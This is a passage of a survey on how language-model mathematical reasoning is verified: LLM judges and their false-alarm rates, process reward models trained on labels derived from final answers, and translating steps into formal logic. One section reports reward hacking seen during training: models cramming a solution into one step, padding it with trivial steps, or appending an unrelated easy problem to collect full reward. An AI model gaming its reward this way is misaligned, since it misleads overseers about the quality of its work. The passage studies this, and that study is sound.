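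A marker who stops at the first error avoids the choice, but may miss a more serious error later. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, observe that models' proofs often contain minor slips before the error that invalidates the whole argument. They had experts read every proof to the end and separate these fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip of notation, which need only a small correction.

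### How a judge works and how to score it

A judge usually receives the problem, the numbered steps and some instructions. Some judges also get a worked solution and a marking scheme, as in the prompt that *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) uses to award marks from 0 to 7. Pandit and colleagues prompt the judge to give reasons and then a verdict. In one version the judge answers yes or no for every step, and in the other it identifies the first wrong step, or gives −1 if there is none. In the yes-or-no version, the whole solution fails if any step fails.

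The same judge can give different verdicts on different runs, so some procedures ask it several times. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research ability in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least three of four verdicts from a cheap model favour it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) collects 15 verdicts and varies how many rejections it takes to fail a solution. Requiring fewer rejections catches more faulty solutions but also fails more sound ones.

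Because of this trade-off, a judge needs two figures. Let A be the share of correct steps that it accepts and R the share of wrong steps that it rejects. Its false alarm rate is 1 − A. Researchers often combine the two figures in one of these ways:

balanced accuracy = (A + R) / 2

balanced F1 = 2AR / (A + R)

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of A and R, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is weighted towards the lower figure, so a high A can't make up for a poor R. A judge that accepted every step would have a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of zero. Its plain accuracy on Hard2Verify would be 58%, because 58% of the steps are correct. The same formulas work for whole solutions.

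### Judges in October 2025

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent olympiad problems. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, and tested 29 judges on them. Five of these judges show the range of performance on individual steps.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
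| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 54.3% | 18.4% |

The weak judges accept almost every step, correct or not. Llama 3.3 70B accepted about nine in ten of the wrong steps. Stronger judges can also accept wrong steps. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong judge among the open models, accepted a step that made a general claim after proving it for only one input, and did not mention that the general case was unproven.

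Some of the same models scored much higher on ProcessBench, a December 2024 benchmark in which judges must find the first error in solutions to mostly easier problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the best ProcessBench score among process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, with a balanced F1 of 78.3%, but it scored only 37.3% on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0% to 2.5%. Most ProcessBench problems have a single answer, which a judge may remember or work out and compare with the solution's. This helps less on Hard2Verify, where nearly four-fifths of the solutions are to open-ended problems. The Hard2Verify solutions also come from stronger models, and their mistakes are harder to see.

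Rejecting a faulty solution is also easier than finding its first error. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the faulty solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 63% of them. Asking for a yes-or-no label on every step, and treating the first "no" as the first error, helped the strongest judges. This method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 for finding the first error from 52.5% to 62.8%, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2% to 33.6%.

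GPT-5 rejected about 6% of correct steps and 14% of completely correct solutions. The average solution has just over nine steps, so if the false alarms on single steps were independent, GPT-5 would have rejected about 42% of the completely correct solutions. Either its false alarms cluster in particular solutions, or the steps of a completely correct solution are easier to confirm.

Letting a judge reason for longer helped more than asking it repeatedly. Reasoning at length raised the balanced F1 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on steps from 61.5% to 74.6%. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts made hardly any difference. Voting can remove random mistakes, but it can't help much if most of the attempts overlook the same error.

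### Correct answers with planted flaws

By 2026 the leading judges were better, but a correct final answer could still mislead them. Sun and colleagues tested this with 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Each solution reaches the right answer, and each has one of four planted flaws:

- In 258, the researchers removed a fact from the question, so the solution uses information that nobody gave it.
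- In 259, they shuffled the order of the steps.
- In 228, they deleted an essential step.
- In 256, a model wrote a circular argument of the kind quoted earlier.

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. Their instructions were to mark down shuffled steps and invented premises, with examples of each. Claude Fable 5 still gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, GPT-5 to 48.4%, and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024, to 74.8%.

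Two comparison sets help explain the result. No model gave full marks more than 2.6% of the time when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, and every model gave them at least 90% of the time when both were right. So these models can tell good solutions from bad ones when the reasoning and the answer are both right or both wrong. But when flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer, many of them solve the problem themselves, find that the answers match and check the steps less critically.

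To test whether the answer causes this, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added one to the final answer, leaving everything else unchanged. Depending on the model, 50% to 87% of the verdicts switched to rejection. This is good evidence that the answer influences the verdict, but it probably overstates the bias, because the changed answer no longer matches the working and so gives the judge a new mistake to find. Hiding the final answer from the judge is an obvious precaution, although a judge that can solve the problem will soon work it out anyway.

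Readers could also disagree about whether the shuffled solutions are flawed. One solution gives a viewer's total for Monday to Thursday as 33 hours before working out the hours for each day. GPT-5.4 recalculated every number and identified the scrambled order, but gave full marks because it found no logical flaw. By a strict definition, the early total doesn't follow from any earlier step. A teacher might still give the student most of the marks, and an engineer who only wanted to reuse the result might not mind the order. The judges' poor performance on solutions with deleted steps is harder to excuse.

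The researchers also gave an easier subset of the problems to 195 adults, who solved 80.8% of them correctly and spotted 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The gap between those two rates was much smaller than it was for most of the models. But the adults found fault with 17% of the sound solutions, a higher false alarm rate than any model had on its own, harder set. People were more suspicious in general, so the smaller gap doesn't show that they were better judges.

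Pandit and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that models check steps more successfully than they produce them. The difficulty of the problems probably explains most of the difference in results. The models made many mistakes when solving olympiad problems, so their checking could be more successful than their solving without being very accurate. They solved nearly all the school problems, which left almost no room for their checking to be more successful.

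### Judging university-level proofs

A judge marking a proof has to assess the argument itself. For VerifierBench, part of AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues collected 888 proofs that models had written for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, had experts mark them, and gave ten models the same task. They compared the models' verdicts with the experts' and used a separate model to check whether each explanation matched the expert's.

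| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 51.0% |

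The best balanced F1 was 76.0% when judges were scored on the verdict alone, and 65.1% when their reason also had to be right. A judge can therefore reject a bad proof by luck, much as a model can reach a right answer by luck. The scores would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, because the researchers selected proofs on which an automatic checker kept changing its verdict.

Claude Opus 4.8 accepts nearly every valid proof, but also most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 catches far more errors but rejects about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treats something minor as serious, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation. The invalid proofs it accepts mostly contain faulty inferences or leave the argument unfinished.

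Better provers don't make better judges overall. On 31 doctoral-level problems that the models both solved and judged, the stronger provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). Training on expert labels did help. Kong and colleagues trained a fairly small model on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs, along with repaired versions of faulty ones. It reached a balanced F1 of 82.1% on 94 proofs it had not seen, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.5. The model reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings do, so one rejection is enough, whereas a majority vote would ignore it. Requiring unanimity raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted by only two points.

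Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBench*, measured leniency by comparing marks instead of verdicts. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof gets 0.75 for a small error that doesn't affect later steps and 0.25 for an early error that leads to more errors. Seven models then marked the same proofs. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 0.18 more than the experts, and Llama 4 Maverick gave 0.36 more. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. These judges are older than the ones in VerifierBench, and their instructions allowed them to output only a number, which may have made their marking less reliable.

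The same scale gives 0.9 to a proof with sound logic that misses an edge case. That is reasonable for a mathematics course, but in engineering the missing case may determine whether the structure stands. An analysis of the rod that left out buckling would deserve much less, even if the rest were excellent.

### How experts grade and what it costs

All of these scores depend on expert labels being correct, but experts disagree too. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually careful attempt at expert grading in *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 mathematicians, three for each problem, to referee the 39 resulting solutions. Two or three referees reported on each solution, which was labelled with a random animal name instead of its system's name.

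The referees chose between four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. The first two counted as a pass. When several referees asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began, the organisers said that revisions were minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix the error without anyone needing to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could receive a verdict no worse than minor revisions, however badly the system had written it.

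Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Howlett could report only that the best system solved "six or seven" because the line between minor and major revisions was hard to draw. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* gives a better idea of how often the referees disagreed. For that 2026 paper, researchers excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors, then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, leaving 16 of about 30. Of those 16, 13 were flawed. Referees can also give the same verdict for different reasons. A chart from the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences shows that a referee might ask for minor revisions because of a mathematical error or poor citations.

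The referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems worked through the routine parts in great detail but hurried over the hardest step, sometimes by only appealing to standard arguments. Counting valid steps would overrate such a proof, because it could have 19 valid steps out of 20 and still fail to prove its result.

This kind of grading takes a lot of expert time. Thirty referees met for two days, which is up to a day and a half of work per solution. By comparison, a solution from GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper on the system that did best. Olympiad solutions take less time to mark, but Pandit and colleagues still spent an average of 90 minutes grading each one and another 63 reviewing the grading.

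First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, also penalized wrong proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank or one acknowledged as partial scored zero. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The problems and the scoring were new, so the results can't be compared directly with those from June.

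### How much a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged solution is faulty depends on how common faulty solutions are, as well as on the judge. Suppose 1,000 solutions have correct answers, but 200 of them have faulty reasoning. A judge flags 80% of the faulty solutions and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800.

The check catches 160 of the 200 faulty solutions and also flags 80 of the 800 sound ones, so one in three of its 240 flags is a false alarm. It passes 760 solutions, of which 40, or about 5%, are faulty. Before the check, 20% of the solutions were faulty.

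If an expert needed 90 minutes per solution, reading only the flagged ones would take 360 hours instead of 1,500 and would find 160 of the 200 faulty solutions.

The VerifierBench rates can go into the same calculation. They come from unusually difficult proofs, so they are only a rough guide to other work.

| Judge | Faulty solutions caught | Sound solutions flagged | Flags that are false alarms | Passed solutions that are faulty |
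|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 147 of 200 | 169 of 800 | 53% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 of 200 | 29 of 800 | 28% | 14% |

Of the three models, Opus 4.8 is the most reliable when it flags an error and the least reliable when it finds none. GPT-5.5 is the better choice for an engineer who will build whatever passes, even though more than half of its flags are false alarms.

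In general, if a share p of the solutions is faulty, and the judge catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are false alarms = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

The share of flags that are false alarms rises quickly as faults become rarer. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues checked, about 1% of the correct answers had faulty arguments. At that rate, 10 of 1,000 solutions with correct answers would be faulty. The first judge would catch eight of them and wrongly flag 99 sound solutions, so 93% of its flags would be false alarms. Of the 893 solutions it passed, two would be faulty.

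## Step scores learned from final answers

A process reward model is trained to give each step of a solution a score, usually between 0 and 1. Most output only numbers, so they take little compute to run, whereas the judges in the previous section are general-purpose models that follow written instructions and can explain their verdicts. Developers use process reward models to pick the best of many attempts at a problem, or to reward a language model for good steps during training.

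Training such a scorer takes very many labelled steps. Because paying experts to label them all is too expensive, many teams derive the labels from final answers. The scorer therefore has some of the weaknesses of final-answer grading.

### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired people to label steps that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had written for competition mathematics problems. The labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, as when it made a poor but technically valid suggestion. They stopped at the first wrong step. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

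The researchers then trained GPT-4 to predict the label after each step. This scorer estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is correct, and the product of those probabilities is the solution's score. If each of the five lines in the rod chain gets 0.95, the chain scores 0.95⁵ = 0.77. A solution with 20 steps at 0.95 each scores only 0.36, so this rule favours short solutions. Some later teams use the lowest step score instead, which would be 0.95 for both.

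On 500 test problems, the scorer chose from up to 1,860 solutions to each, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. It did better than a majority vote or a scorer trained only on final answers. But in this test, a solution with the right answer counts as a success even if its reasoning is faulty.

The labellers mostly saw convincing solutions with wrong answers, because the scorer must have missed at least one error in each. This used their time efficiently, but it also meant that they saw relatively few solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning.

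### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with an automatic estimate. To label a step, they gave a model the problem and the solution up to that step, and had it finish the solution K times. If c of the K continuations reach the known answer, then

step score = c / K

They used K = 8 continuations per step for their training data, so a step with six successful continuations scores 6/8 = 0.75. They also tried a "hard" label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, and trained their scorer on it. Under the hard label, scores of 6/8 and 1/8 both become 1.

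This score is the statistical measure of utility from the first section, not of validity. Suppose a model analysing the steel rod writes, "Any rod stressed below its yield strength is safe." This is false, but at 3 kN every continuation will correctly conclude that the rod is safe, so the step scores 8/8 = 1. The table compares this false step with a true one, using two extreme cases for the model that writes the continuations.

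| Step | Load | Score if the continuing model checks only stress | Score if it always checks buckling too |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The area is 314 mm²" (true) | 3 kN | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| "The area is 314 mm²" (true) | 10 kN | 0/8 | 8/8 |
| "Any rod stressed below its yield strength is safe" (false) | 3 kN | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| "Any rod stressed below its yield strength is safe" (false) | 10 kN | 0/8 | 8/8 |

The true step and the false step get identical scores throughout. A sound step scores 0 if the model that continues from it is too weak to finish the problem, and a false step scores 1 if the model is strong enough to correct it.

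Real models fall between these extremes. At 10 kN, the false principle would probably lead some continuations to skip the buckling check, so it would score somewhat lower than the true step. The method relies on such differences, but there is none at 3 kN.

Sampling more continuations makes c/K more precise but also makes the hard label more likely to pass a faulty step. If each continuation from a faulty step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^K. That is 34% for K = 4, 57% for K = 8 and 99.9% for K = 64. In the Math-Shepherd study, Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. The hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time at K = 4, and less often as K grew. For the same reason, a "correct" label based on one success in eight is unreliable. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal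 Process Reward Models* (2026) derives this result formally.

### How often the labels are wrong

The labels are much less accurate on harder problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels at K = 8 with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. The two agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models generated the continuations. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached only 63.1%.

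In one of their examples, the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A solution correctly finds that 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the correct answer is 40. A scorer trained on continuation labels gave the false step 88.9 out of 100.

Their example of the opposite error is less convincing. The same scorer gave only 40.3 to a step that converts 212 from base 3 to 23, which is the right result. But the printed step has a 1 where a 2 belongs before it reaches 23, so a low score is somewhat reasonable.

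Noisy labels produce poor scorers. Xie and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 128,000 solutions labelled this way. On ProcessBench, its balanced F1 was 30.4%, and it located the first error in only about 13% of the faulty solutions to olympiad-level problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports a balanced F1 of 56.5% for a scorer of the same size trained on PRM800K's human labels.

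Wang and colleagues had found the reverse, that their automatic labels beat PRM800K. They attributed this to having four times as much data, drawn from models more like the ones they tested. But they also used a different test, which measured how often the scorer picked a solution with the right answer. Labels based on reaching the right answer naturally suit that task.

### Attempts to repair the labels

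Several teams have tried to remove the noise. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, adjust for the strength of the model that writes the continuations. They measure how often it solves the problem from scratch and divide the step's score by that rate, capping the result at 1. If the model solves a problem half the time and succeeds in three of eight continuations from a step, the step's score rises from 0.375 to 0.75. This prevents sound steps from scoring low merely because the problem is hard for a weak model. They apply the adjustment only near the first step from which every continuation fails, and use hard labels elsewhere.

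They also save computation by labelling steps only in solutions with wrong answers. Running eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 runs, so if the model usually solves a problem, they treat every step in its right-answer solutions as correct. The method uses 6% as much computation as ordinary continuation labelling. They report that it raised balanced F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9% to 59.1%, but the lower figure matches the one Rahman and colleagues list for a Qwen model that was not trained as a scorer. If that model is the baseline, the gain includes the benefit of any scorer training, not just of this labelling method.

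Xie and colleagues addressed overrated steps by having a judge read each successful continuation and counting the continuation as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step. This raised agreement with human labels to as much as 71.0%. They then used the scorer to revise labels that differed strongly from its own scores, and retrained it several times. In the example about 10,101, the score of the false step fell from 88.9 to 35.8.

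*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) checks solutions using both continuations and a judge, and keeps a solution only if both methods place the error at the same step. This left about 40% of 860,000 solutions. A scorer trained on them did much better than one trained on continuation labels alone, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the judge.

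Rahman and colleagues label steps without using any known answers. A model writes 16 critiques of every step in a solution, and a majority vote decides each step's label. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single critique. Giving the critic the correct answer instead of taking a vote produced a slightly worse scorer. The researchers attribute this to the critic approving flawed steps in solutions with right answers and rejecting sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

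| Source of the step labels | Balanced F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Continuations only (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4% |
| Continuations, minus those that correct the step (Xie and colleagues) | 44.3% |
| The same, with repeated relabelling (Xie and colleagues) | 57.4% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5% |
| Continuations adjusted for the model's strength (Ding and colleagues) | 59.1% |
| Vote over written critiques (Rahman and colleagues) | 67.5% |
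| Agreement between continuations and a judge (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 73.5% |

The table is only a rough ranking of the methods because these scorers differ in size and amount of training data. The last scorer learned from about 1.5 million solutions and the one above it from about 63,000. A larger version of the last scorer did far worse on olympiad-level work (see the previous section).

Most of these repairs would not help with the rod at 3 kN. A model that always says "safe" answers that problem correctly every time, so Ding and colleagues' adjustment changes nothing. Xie and colleagues' filter removes nothing, because no continuation needs to correct the false principle. If a judge objects to the missing buckling check, it disagrees with the continuations, and the consensus filter discards the example. Only the written critiques could label the step as wrong, and only if the critic considers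 buckling.

### Missing conditions and other subjects

*PRMBench* (2025) tests scorers separately on redundant steps, unsound steps, and sensitivity to details such as critical conditions and implicit requirements. The last category includes a test of sensitivity to prerequisites, which is the closest of these tests to checking for an omitted constraint.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels got 53.4 overall and 51.9 on prerequisites. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best scorer in the table above, got 71.0 for detecting unsound steps but only 57.6 on prerequisites, which rose to 60.2 after further training on planning problems. Even a scorer that is fairly good at recognising a bad step is therefore much weaker when the fault is a missing condition.

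There is little evidence about engineering. Lightman and colleagues tested their mathematics scorer on recent American school exams by having it choose from 100 solutions to each question. It picked the right answer to 86.7% of physics questions, compared with 82.2% for a majority vote, and to 80.0% of chemistry questions, compared with 71.7%. The physics exam had only 45 questions, so the scorer got just two more right than the majority vote. *SCI-PRM* (2026) notes that research on step scorers for chemistry, biomedicine and earth science is scarce, although reasoning in those subjects must be consistent with physical laws and experimental facts as well as logic.

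Results from other fields suggest that label quality depends heavily on the kind of step. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies continuation labels to writing software tests, and human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels (about 10%). *PRO-Step* (2026) uses labels from a judge model to train a scorer for models that search for documents before answering. A second, stronger model agreed closely with those labels on answers (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but hardly at all on intermediate reasoning (0.12). The labellers had to decide whether a passage of reasoning added useful new information, which is more subjective than whether it was valid.

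### When the step score becomes the target

A scorer's weaknesses matter more in reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes several solutions to a problem, each receives a reward, and training makes solutions like the highest-scoring ones more likely. If the scorer has a weakness, training will tend to favour solutions that exploit it. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as a reason to use checked answers, which are hard to fake when the checker is reliable.

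Rahman and colleagues observed three ways of gaming the scorer. One arose when each correct step in an n-step solution earned 1/n of a point. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as one step could earn the full point, so the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. The scorer still tried to divide that step into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the credit.

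Another scheme had the opposite effect. It used the formula

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 if the scorer accepts the solution and 0 if it does not. Consider the rod at 10 kN, with four true lines and a false conclusion. The reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model spreads the same four lines over 19 trivial ones, it gets 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 for the same mistake. In the experiment, the model's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 as training went on, with simple additions broken into several calculations. This scheme gave the worst test accuracy of the four they compared.

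The most damaging trick did not require step rewards. When the researchers did not restrict the response format, the model learned to end its response with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The scorer graded the added problem and gave full reward, while accuracy on the real test problems fell almost to zero.

Allowing only one answer with nothing after it, and rewarding only the scorer's final verdict, gave good results. A scorer that wrote a critique of each step before that verdict raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for rewarding correct answers. A version that marked the steps without explanation reached 44.1%, although it was slightly better at finding errors on ProcessBench. The accuracy figures measure only final answers, so they don't establish that the trained model's reasoning became sounder.

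### What rewarding answers alone leaves behind

Rewarding only answers avoids these tricks, but it can leave faulty reasoning in place. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for final answers, to 146 competition problems. Graduate students in mathematics checked the reasoning and found it sound for only 58 of the 117 right answers, and for none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

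The researchers blame answer-based training for the faulty reasoning, but they didn't compare these models with any trained on step rewards, or with the same models before training. They therefore show that faulty reasoning persists after this training, but not that the training causes it. They also state that 57.7% of sampled solutions from a widely used training set contain flaws. Their table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers from that set with *sound* reasoning, so the figure in the text appears to be a mistake.

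Other results are more favourable to answer rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if its answer and reasoning are both correct, and finds that answer rewards raise the success rate from early in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that right answers with invalid reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems. In that paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning and may have been more lenient than Guo and colleagues' graduate students.

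These findings are compatible. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30%, rewarding right answers will favour sound reasoning on average. But on problems where both always succeed, such as the rod at 3 kN, both get the same reward. Adding the 10 kN version to the training problems would restore the difference in reward.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using grade-school word problems and a very small model with half a billion parameters. They calculated the step reward by matching each step to a calculation in a reference solution, not by using a learned scorer. They also checked the logic of the reasoning on 45 of the test questions.

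| Reward | Right answers | Logically valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half and half | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract claims that they improved both. On those 45 questions, the model trained only on step rewards had the smallest share of steps matching the reference, even though its training rewarded such matches. Its solutions were long and often contradicted themselves. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences could partly be chance, and the good result for the 90/10 mixture needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

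Pham and colleagues found clearer benefits from step scoring with larger models on their questions about supplied texts. Rewarding only the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved those answers but lowered its faithfulness score, which measures how well the text supports the steps, from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a step scorer's reward improved both answers and faithfulness compared with answer rewards alone, for this model and for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

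Mang and colleagues instead rewarded solutions according to a marking scheme written for each problem, which cut miracle steps by 71%.

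## Translating steps into a form a computer can check

Judges and process reward models estimate whether a step is sound, and a correct final answer can skew their estimates. A theorem prover is a program that instead applies fixed rules of logic to work out what follows from a set of formulas. It can't process English, so a language model usually has to translate the reasoning chain into formulas first, and many of the method's errors arise in that translation.

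### The rod chain as formulas

The language model turns each sentence into a formula and lists the premises each step relies on. The prover then adds the negation of the step to those premises. If this produces a contradiction, the premises can't be true while the step is false, so the step follows from them. Otherwise, the prover adds the step itself instead, and a contradiction means that the premises rule the step out. If neither test produces a contradiction, the premises leave the step undecided.

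The stress-only chain for the rod at 10 kN would come out like this:

| Line | Formula | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Area is between 313.5 and 314.5 mm² | Diameter, area formula | Follows |
| 2 | Stress is between 31.75 and 31.85 MPa | Load, diameter, area and stress formulas | Follows |
| 3 | Yield strength is 250 MPa | Problem statement | Given |
| 4 | The rod does not yield | Lines 2 and 3, rule for yielding | Follows |
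| 5 | The rod is safe | Line 4 | Undecided |

The opposite of line 4 is that the rod yields. A rod yields only if its stress reaches the yield strength, and this rod's stress is below 32 MPa, so the prover finds a contradiction and accepts the line. For line 5, the prover can assume either that the rod is safe or that it is unsafe without reaching a contradiction, because no premise connects yielding with safety, so it reports line 5 as the step that fails.

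Lines 1 and 2 use ranges to allow for rounding. The exact area is 314.159... mm², so a literal translation, "area = 314", is false, and the prover would reject a line that an engineer would accept. Basic logic has no built-in arithmetic, so a calculation like this needs a solver that handles numbers, such as Z3.

A step that passes must be true whenever its premises are, provided that the formulas match the sentences and the prover has no bugs. Fluent writing can't influence the result. But the check doesn't show that the premises are true, so line 4 would still pass if the problem gave the wrong yield strength.

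### Results on logic puzzles

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds this method into a system called MATP and tests it on 10,830 solutions that ten models wrote for 1,083 logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion is true or false. One set, ProntoQA-OOD, is about invented creatures ("every gorpus is a zumpus"). ProofWriter uses simple sentences about people and animals, and FOLIO uses everyday English about real subjects.

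In MATP, GPT-4o translates the facts, the steps and the conclusion into formal logic together, which helps it use the same symbol for the same thing. A prover called Vampire then labels each step true, false or unknown. MATP discards the false and unknown steps and tests whether the true ones alone prove the conclusion. This catches correct answers whose steps are true but don't prove them. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Fiona is not big, but it had proved that Anne is big, which was true but didn't support the answer.

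MATP tests each step against the facts of the puzzle, not against the steps before it, so a step that skips some of the reasoning passes if its statement is true. The final test, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, also seems to pass a chain that includes the correct conclusion among its steps, because that step is true and implies the conclusion.

To measure accuracy, the researchers labelled the steps of 600 solutions by hand and compared MATP with two judges. They scored each with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (what share of the steps given that label were labelled correctly) and recall (what share of the steps that should have that label received it).

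| Puzzles | MATP | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Solutions MATP could not analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94.3% | 47.8% | 61.3% | 1.0% |
| ProofWriter | 91.2% | 49.4% | 42.4% | 1.2% |
| FOLIO | 84.4% | 45.2% | 37.6% | 31.9% |

Part of MATP's apparently enormous advantage comes from the scoring. The judges often confused "false" with "unknown", which matters little to someone who only wants to know which steps to distrust. A second test used 200 ProntoQA-OOD chains, some with planted faults. The task was to sort whole chains by whether their steps were true and whether they proved the conclusion. MATP sorted 99% correctly, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81% for GPT-4o, both of which are well behind today's best models.

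The last column of the table is more worrying for practical use. MATP makes up to three attempts at a translation, retrying when the prover's verdict on the conclusion disagrees with the answer key. Even so, 29% of the FOLIO translations that the prover could run gave a verdict that disagreed with the key, in some cases because the key was mistaken. MATP set these translations aside as failures, but an engineer with a new design has no answer key, so similar failures would look like ordinary results.

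The retries also amount to grading the translations by their final answers, so a bad translation that happens to give the right verdict will pass, just as a bad argument can pass when it reaches the right answer.

Some of the translation errors were elementary. GPT-4o wrote "and" for "or", left out that a band was a boy band, and used two different symbols for the same job. It also failed on "Airbus made more revenue than Boeing last year" because it used a "greater than" sign, which the notation didn't allow. Engineering arguments often rely on such comparisons. MATP also deletes uncertain sentences before translation, including those with words like "possible", so a remark that buckling is possible might never reach the prover.

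### Proofs written in formal notation from the start

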